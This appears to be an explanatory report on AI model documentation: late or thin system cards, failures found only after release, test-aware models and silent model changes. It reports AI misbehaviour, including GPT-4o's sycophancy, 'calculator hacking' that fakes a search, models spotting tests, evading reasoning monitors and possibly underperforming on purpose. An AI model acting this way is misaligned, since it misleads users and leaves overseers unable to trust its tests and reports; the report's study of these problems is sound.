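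The exemption also depends on what else a company sells. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini together with a system card. The card did not cover GPT-4.1, so it was no help to a hospital using that model. Any company with a stronger model could use the same argument to leave all its cheaper models undocumented, and the cheaper models may have more users.

### Releases to a few customers first

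Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon". According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, organisations that defend against cyber attacks got it first, through a scheme called Fairwind, while Google's engineers were already using it for daily work. Google planned to use feedback from these early users to improve the safeguards before offering the model to developers, companies and the public. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach to safety on 13 October, the date Google's list gives for the model card.

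Whether this counts as a delay depends on when the release took place. The lag is up to 13 days if the release was when the first partners got the model, but would be shorter, and might be zero, if it was when ordinary customers could first use it. Waiting was useful because a report written on 30 September would have described safeguards that Google was still changing. In the meantime, though, the partners were testing the model on security problems, where its errors could matter a great deal, and everyone else had to rely on Google's announcement to judge a model already in use.

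OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, followed a similar course in 2025. The company first offered it to subscribers on its most expensive plan and published the system card 23 days later, on the day it extended the tool to a cheaper plan. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to a group of partners for defensive work as a return to the cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019. If such releases become the usual first stage for the most capable models, rules that measure time from the public launch will miss the first weeks of use.

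### Whether writing the report takes the time

Model reports have grown much longer since the two-page cards of 2018. If writing and checking them caused the delays, the longest reports should be the most delayed.

| Model | Approximate pages | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first card | 6 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 7, plus references | 42 at most |
| Grok 4.5 | 22 | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 40 | 0 |
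| Muse Spark | 160 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | More than 200 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14 for the card, 217 for the safety report | 13 at most |

Reports that take longer to appear are not generally longer. Google took 22 days to publish six pages, while Anthropic had more than 200 ready at launch. The two SpaceXAI cards are the best comparison, because the same company produced them about four weeks apart. The card for Grok 4.6 was nearly twice as long as the one for Grok 4.5, and it is dated the day of the launch.

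This shows that a company can have a long report ready on time if it plans for one. It doesn't show how long the writing took, since Anthropic may have started months before the release. A company that starts writing after the launch will be late even with a short card. SpaceXAI may have done some of the work on its Grok 4.5 card after the launch. The card compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, a day after Grok 4.5 first became available. Unless SpaceXAI had earlier access to Sol, it was still adding results after its own launch.

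Checking results also takes time, and a company that skips it may publish mistakes. SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August with *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). Five days later it corrected four sets of results, including those for hacking, self-harm and honesty, so readers waited almost as long for the right figures as the 6 days they had waited for the Grok 4.5 card. SpaceXAI also revised that card, on 20 July. A developer that wants to publish promptly and correctly has to finish testing earlier, which either delays the launch or leaves less time for the tests.

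Companies have faced few consequences for late reports so far. The commitments were voluntary, and Google's delay with the Gemini 2.5 Pro report led mainly to several critical articles and a letter. A company that postpones a launch to finish a model card, however, may lose customers to a competitor. Bankston argued in April 2025 that if companies kept failing to honour their promises, lawmakers would have to write enforceable requirements.

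This gives companies a motive to publish late, but doesn't prove that the motive caused any particular delay. Some companies became faster after the criticism. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month. According to the card, it contained more information than previous ones. SpaceXAI's delay fell from up to 42 days to 6 and then to 0. The public criticism may have helped, but the companies also gained practice, and new laws began to require reports at about the same time. The change was not universal, since Meta took 20 days in April 2026.

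### What the reports leave out

A report can arrive on time and still contain too little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) scored AI companies on 100 indicators covering how they build models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and included companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models, and much of that would not appear in a safety report.

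*AI Transparency Atlas*, from the same year, by contrast placed xAI among the best providers, with about 80% of the information on its checklist, while most had less than 60%. Nearly half the marks are for safety tests and critical risks, and an automated system checked whether each item was present. xAI could therefore do well there with a card that covered the expected safety topics, and badly on an index that also covered data and computing power, though neither score measures the quality of the tests.

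The Atlas also examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and the documentation of five frontier models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A hospital comparing several models would have to search each card, and might wrongly conclude that a developer had left something out.

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, developers should report the details a reader needs to interpret a score, including how they built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's abilities, how well humans do on the same questions, and how the score affected their conclusion about risk.

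The cards for two Grok models show why such details matter. The Grok 4 card gave the human experts' score of 22.1% on the virology test, so readers could see that the model had done far better. The Grok 4.5 card is three times as long and reports a score of 65.5% on a version of the test that includes images, but its biology section has no human score. In the same section, SpaceXAI describes the model's knowledge as "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold. A reader with only the newer card could not tell whether 65.5% was worrying. The card's only jailbreak result is that the model, under attack, answered 0.73% of the requests it should have refused. This figure is not broken down by type of attack, so the average could hide a technique that worked almost every time.

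Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the May version broke the safety rules for text 8.6% less than Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, but not how often either model broke them, so readers could not tell how safe the new version was. The card also stated that outside testers had examined the model for biological and other weapons risks, but that it would report "solely on internal evaluations". This omission was one of the lawmakers' complaints. Google later gave an assurance that outsiders had tested the model, without saying what they had found.

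Longer reports can fix many of these omissions. Meta's card for Llama 4 in April 2025 was about as short as Google's, and experts criticised it for that. A year later, Meta's report on Muse Spark included the prompts and settings for some of its tests, estimates of statistical uncertainty, and a table in which competing models often did better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation and on independent outside testing.

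Even a long report can leave out what readers need. In a review also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the report's 217 pages but complained that they often gave the wrong details, with scores that readers had no way to interpret. Mowshowitz also accused Google of choosing comparisons selectively. The report compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest example was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

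Only an expert with plenty of time would notice a change in which older models Argon is compared with in a report of that length. Most people will read the 14-page card, where, according to Mowshowitz, Google summarised its adversarial testing by saying that the results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Google could make the long report easier to check by comparing Argon with the same older models on every measure and giving each threshold next to the score.

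## Behaviour and abilities found only after release

Even a timely, detailed report can describe only what testing revealed. A developer might run thousands or millions of tests before a launch, while users of the most popular models send billions of requests a day. Some failures are too rare to appear in the tests. Others are common in use but are missed because the developer has no test for them or because the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

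### What a clean test result allows

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that any one conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n conversations in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 10,000 tests, the formula gives these results:

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests | Expected cases in 100 million conversations |
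|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 100 |

A developer who sees no failures can use the same formula to work out how often the model might still fail. The usual method is to solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the failure rate at which n tests would all be clean only 5% of the time. For large n, p is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. After 10,000 clean tests it is 0.03%, or 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't rule out 30,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean tests.

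The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the testers recognise failures. The first assumption is false for Tern, the hypothetical model whose developer tested it only in English. If a tenth of Tern's conversations are in Spanish and it fails in 1% of those, it fails in 0.1% of all conversations, or 100,000 in 100 million. That is more than three times the calculated upper bound, and further tests in English would never reveal these failures.

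Asking each question once can also be misleading, because a model chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same request safely one time and harmfully the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small models with downloadable weights. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness. For the safest of the five, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Frontier models may do much better, but an attacker can repeat a request to them too.

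### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known failure of this kind, the behaviour was common but OpenAI had no test for it, so running more of its existing tests wouldn't have caught it. On 24 April 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, so some users had the flattering model for around five days.

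OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each check had found before the launch.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on harm by malicious users, with no launch test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

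OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than a few experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together made the model more sycophantic. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

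If this explanation is right, it also shows why the user trial failed. People who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly, so the fault looked like an improvement, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in that result. The company has since added sycophancy to its launch tests and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the figures look good.

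### Behaviour that users noticed first

Within two days of Grok 4's release on 9 July 2025, before xAI had published a model card, users found that the model sometimes looked up the views of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, when asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requested a one-word answer. The model searched the web for Musk's stance and the social network X for his posts, then answered "Israel". Another user got "Palestine" after the model searched for earlier statements by Grok.

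xAI's instructions to Grok 4 did not include consulting Musk. Willison guessed that the model worked out what its opinion should be from the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis. Willison (2025) also recorded that xAI instructed Grok 4 not to trust outside sources about its own identity, because when users asked for its surname, it had searched the web and picked up a viral joke in which it called itself "MechaHitler".

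A handful of reports can't establish how often Grok 4 did this, though Willison's immediate success suggests it wasn't rare for this kind of question. A tester could still easily have missed it. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, the model wrote a long comparison of both sides. To notice the behaviour, a tester would have needed the right wording, a model connected to live search, and a reason to read the searches as well as the answer.

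A developer can also notice a behaviour and take months to explain it. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" asked for the word to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. OpenAI wasn't alarmed, but it looked for the cause after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

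Two thirds of the mentions of goblins came from the 2.5% of responses written in an optional "Nerdy" style, so they were roughly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. OpenAI found that a reward meant to teach this style had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same relative rate in other styles, which is good evidence that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. OpenAI removed the reward, but only after it had started training GPT-5.5, which had the habit as well. The company published its explanation in April 2026, more than five months after the first count.

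Mentioning goblins does little harm, but training could spread a more serious habit in the same way, and researchers might not have a distinctive word to count. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited use inside the company had revealed failures that existing tests had missed, and that the company had paused access to the model.

### Abilities that grow after release

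People can learn to get more out of a model even if its weights never change. Users find better prompts, software companies connect the model to new tools, and others let it work on a problem for two days instead of two hours.

The effect of running time is fairly easy to measure. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and tracked how far they got as they used more tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). Scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, the largest budget the institute tried, so a tester with a smaller budget would have underestimated the models.

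Building a hard enough test can also take months. On 1 December 2026, 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that it and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. The institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If that work had started on the day GPT-6 Astra was released, it would have finished in February 2027.

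| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had to take administrative control of the network's research section. The institute had not planted a way in and gave them only the objective. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools to take control.

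Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The models ran without their safeguards, and no security staff were defending the network. The institute turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login credentials. Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". The result therefore doesn't show that either model could break into a well-defended company from outside, but the institute thinks better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance could improve their results.

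A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would probably have recorded no successes. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, and its cheapest reported run cost about $50, which suggests that even that run used more than 20 million.

Between September and December, outsiders learned more about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, which probably didn't change in that time. Around the time of the model's release, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that it solved 39% of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, and none of the hardest, "Elite" ones. Those figures may well be accurate, but they came from different tasks, and a company reading them could not have known that the model would get through a hardened network in every completed run.

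### When a model recognises a test

Apollo Research could conclude little from its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, partly because both models often mentioned that they might be in a test. Most tests don't look much like real use. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge which came from tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records in every group of conventional tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. In 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing it, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

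A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Anthropic examined this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which called out or refused to continue with a test about 13% of the time. Researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that became active in suspicious or artificial situations. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model then mentioned tests much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. Awareness of testing therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of its good results. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its principles, which would be a fairly innocent explanation, but acknowledges that the results are less reliable whatever the cause.

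OpenAI's recent reports contain similar warnings. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, later Astra models will always know when they are being tested. Two models are weak evidence for this prediction, but a developer would be wise to assume it when planning tests. Transformer reported that OpenAI admitted it would probably not notice if GPT-6 Astra secretly underperformed on purpose. Six days after publishing that model's card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

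If a model recognises nearly all its tests and behaves better as a result, the 3/n rule doesn't limit how often it might misbehave in real use. Ten thousand clean tests still give an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of misbehaviour, but only in conversations that the model takes for tests, and another million tests of the same kind won't change that. Reports can be firmer about abilities that a model has demonstrated, because it can hide an ability but can't fake a successful attack on a properly designed network. Misbehaviour in a test is harder to interpret, since a model may treat a target it believes is imaginary in ways it wouldn't treat a real one.

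### Estimating failures too rare to see

Counting failures loses information, because a refusal counts as zero whether the chance of a harmful answer was one in a hundred or one in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for every request in the test. They then extrapolate from how the risk rises among the ten most dangerous requests to the much larger number that users will send.

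To do this they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. For the riskiest requests, the points often lie close to a straight line, which can be extended to rarer requests. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the riskiest request in 100 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it falls by a third with every tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 should then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a 1 in 460 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or a 1 in 60 chance. The developer can make these estimates without having observed any harmful answers.

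Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. In most of these experiments they measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence or keyword, which is quicker to calculate but less realistic than the chance of any useful answer.

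The method did worse on prompts that real people had written. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to about 2,000, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

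Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons why forecasts from a small sample of prompts can be wrong. The points may curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or the sample may lack a rare and especially dangerous kind of prompt. No calculation can detect that kind of prompt from a sample that gives no hint of it, so they propose training the model to fail more predictably. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changed the model very little cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2. They have trained only small models this way, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

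Angell and colleagues measure the chance of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the model repeatedly. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful answers, and correct for the alteration. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a certain answer, they count that answer as one hundredth of an answer. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often don't have.

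### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use by building them from ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, removed identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated system searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders counted the known kinds. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check their predictions.

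One study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For types of forbidden content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the study's method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused failures before, were correct 54% of the time. Those prompts are good for finding weaknesses but are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter those weaknesses.

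Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures, though they had updated the method after the model's release. For 11 of the 20, their predictions were more accurate than assuming no change, but overall they were no better. The method was more useful when the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

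The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test software and the real service, and have since fixed a likely cause. Run on older data, the automated search would have found calculator hacking before the launch of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. That is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

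Replaying real conversations also solves much of the problem of models noticing that they are being tested. In replays, GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic, whereas the rates in conventional tests were often hundreds of times higher. Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private data, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024. With these, the method correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

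If this method had been applied to the GPT-4o update, the replies would have contained the flattery, because the prompts came from ordinary users. The method would have detected the flattery only if a grader or the automated search had treated it as a fault. Forecasting from a small sample would not have helped, because someone must first choose which behaviour to measure.

Replaying past conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including a case. Extrapolation is meant for such failures, but Jones and colleagues checked theirs on simulated use of at most 500,000 requests, and a service with billions of requests a day would require extrapolating much further. They also did not test what happens when attackers adapt to a new model.

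Both methods depend on past or sampled requests resembling future ones, but people ask a more capable model for different things. Few users would have given a two-day task to a model that stopped after an hour, so the old conversations contain hardly any such tasks to replay.

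## Models that change after their report is written

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025 did not change the model's name.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change many things without renaming it:

- The weights. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek repeated the later stages of training for its V4 Flash model and put the result behind the existing name `deepseek-v4-flash`, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).
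- The numerical precision. Rounding the weights to fewer digits, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers.
- The system prompt, meaning the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In 2025, users of Grok on X received a wrongly modified prompt on three occasions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recount in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).
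- The safety filters. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default, and OpenAI's own service doesn't, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). The same model can therefore behave differently in the two places.
- The routing. GPT-5 consists of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, as *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) explains. If OpenAI adjusts the router, a question that used to reach the reasoning model may go to the fast one.
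- The tools, such as web search, and the software that prepares text and images for the model.

Many of these changes are improvements, but even a fix can make earlier test results out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a fault in how it encoded images for them. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, because the results of any vision tests run in those three days partly reflected the fault.

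Companies can also change a model's behaviour by accident. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. The faults took weeks to discover, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

### Aliases in practice

An alias hides a change of model because the customer's software sends the same name before and after the change. OpenAI released new versions of `chat-latest` on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. In June the name referred to the "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and by August it referred to the latest model available to paying subscribers. OpenAI says that the model behind the name changes, and recommends other names for commercial products.

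The name `deepseek-chat` sounds more like one particular model, but it covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

| Version behind `deepseek-chat` | Start date | Days until the next version |
|---|---|---|
| V2-0517 | 17 May 2024 | 42 |
| V2-0628 | 28 June 2024 | 69 |
| V2.5 | 5 September 2024 | 96 |
| V2.5-1210 | 10 December 2024 | 16 |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 88 |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 150 |
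| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 32 |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | 7 |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 63 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 144 |

Half of these versions lasted about two months or less. Some changes were large. The March 2025 version, for example, scored 59.4 on a mathematics competition, compared with 39.6 for its predecessor. In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the name to V4 Flash and announced that it would retire the name in July.

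DeepSeek logged all of these changes, so customers who read the log could follow them, but the entries for the ten releases contain no safety test results. A hospital that had tested `deepseek-chat` for dangerous errors on 22 September 2025 would have been using a new model a week later, with no published information about whether it was as safe.

A version number in a model's name does not always show whether the model still matches its report. DeepSeek retired V4 Flash in September 2026, after the new weights of July, and temporarily sent requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to the newer V4.1 Flash for compatibility. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only one name for the model, `gpt-6-astra`. OpenAI calls it a snapshot, but the name has no date that a customer could compare with the system card.

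### Whether an outsider can match a model to its report

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can check that the model in a safety report is the one customers get. They scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services, most of which run models from several developers. The scorecard had 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement notices and safety tests, plus four more for the hosts.

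One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary customer access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then audited whether the evidence justified the scores. Nobody independently scored the companies a second time, so the study doesn't measure how much two raters would have disagreed.

The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The totals are a rough guide because they combine questions about safety reports with questions about how many days' notice a company gives before retiring a model, so the answers to individual questions are more useful.

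| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety test results in figures | 7 |
| A documented way to stay on an exact version | 5 |
| A log of changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 |
| A list of the snapshots its aliases point to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to match a response to an evaluation | 0 |

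The count for behaviour changes is uncertain because the paper gives it as four in the text but three in the code beside it. Most of the companies publish safety results, so the main gap is between those results and the model in use, and it is wider for chatbots. None of the seven companies to which the question applied disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running, so a regulator who tests the chatbot can't assume that business customers get the same model.

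Anthropic is the company that names the version it tested. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it states that it evaluated the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall say this only partly meets the requirement, because some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest score from several snapshots, as with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic got no point for matching responses to evaluations, because the model name in a response comes from Anthropic itself and outsiders can't verify it. The paper's appendix sets a less demanding standard, requiring only that public information connect the model to its evaluation, and under that standard Anthropic has a reasonable claim to the point. The zero is therefore good evidence that no company offers proof of the match, but some companies still give readers much more information than others. A low score isn't evidence that a company has secretly changed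 a model.

### The GPT-5 example

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 to show where a report can no longer be matched to a model. Suppose the hospital uses GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface and wants to know which safety results apply to the model it is using.

1. It opens the system card, which concentrates on two models, `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* presents them as the successors to o3 and GPT-4o.
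2. It looks for those models among the versions on sale and finds the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The card doesn't state which snapshot produced its results. The date is the day OpenAI released GPT-5, so the hospital could reasonably guess that this is the one, but it couldn't confirm the guess.
3. It sends a request and gets a response with a model name attached. OpenAI supplies that name, and the hospital has no independent way to check the weights, the system prompt or the filters behind it.
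4. It looks up the rules on what the model should refuse. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, so they don't show which rules were in force for the tested version.
5. It considers repeating the tests itself, and finds that OpenAI's terms restrict some uses by competitors. A hospital is probably safe, but a company that also builds AI models might not be.

OpenAI could fix the second step by adding the snapshot's name to the card. The third is much harder to fix because OpenAI would have to prove what is running on its servers.

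The scores for older models in the card have a similar problem. OpenAI took them from the latest live versions of those models and warned that they might differ slightly from the scores at launch. It gave the same warning in its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, adding that results vary somewhat between runs. If o3's score in the GPT-5 card differs from the one in o3's own card, a reader can't tell whether the model changed or the score varied between runs.

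### Detecting a change from outside

The best-known early evidence that versions of a model differ comes from a 2023 paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The fall does not show that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics. The researchers asked both versions to reason step by step. The March version did so, in answers averaging 638 characters, but the June version's answers averaged four characters. The June version called nearly every number composite (not prime), and since half of them were composite, it got about half right. Without the request to reason, even the March version scored only 59.6%. OpenAI had given the two snapshots different dates, so neither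 had changed silently. But the study does show that a March report on "GPT-4" could badly mislead someone using the June version.

Running a large set of questions every day is expensive, so later researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect changes. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some services let customers see the highest of these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to each service every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the answer. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages. In tests on small models, it could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year.

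The researchers monitored 189 combinations of model and provider over more than four months, most of them for only part of that time. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per year of monitoring. Thirty-four affected models with downloadable weights, whose users might expect more stability, and none affected the 19 OpenAI models. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and the researchers had no confirmed list of changes to check against. Of the providers they asked, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

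Many services don't reveal probabilities. The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's words. It looks for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to give two different first words, at the setting that makes it choose the likeliest one. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. If an unchanged model gives each word half the time, the chance of ten identical answers in a row is:

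2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.002

Ten identical answers are therefore strong evidence of a change. The researchers used several prompts, with fewer samples from each, and found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. One of these changes matched an entry in the change log of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model twice the size.

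Neither method works as designed on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI doesn't let customers see the model's probabilities or adjust the randomness of its answers. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) needs neither. It asks about obscure facts, including some that the model consistently gets wrong, and compares the pattern of answers with a reference. Its field audits found that 7 of 28 services were inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. Once a reference exists, checking Astra costs about $0.67.

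A dishonest seller might substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any normal settings. An ordinary change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, so the method can distinguish it from occasional substitution.

These methods compare one set of answers with another, or with those of a model the tester already has. They can detect that a reseller has swapped models, or that a service has changed from one day to the next. But they can't show that the answers come from the model the company tested unless its safety report names the version.

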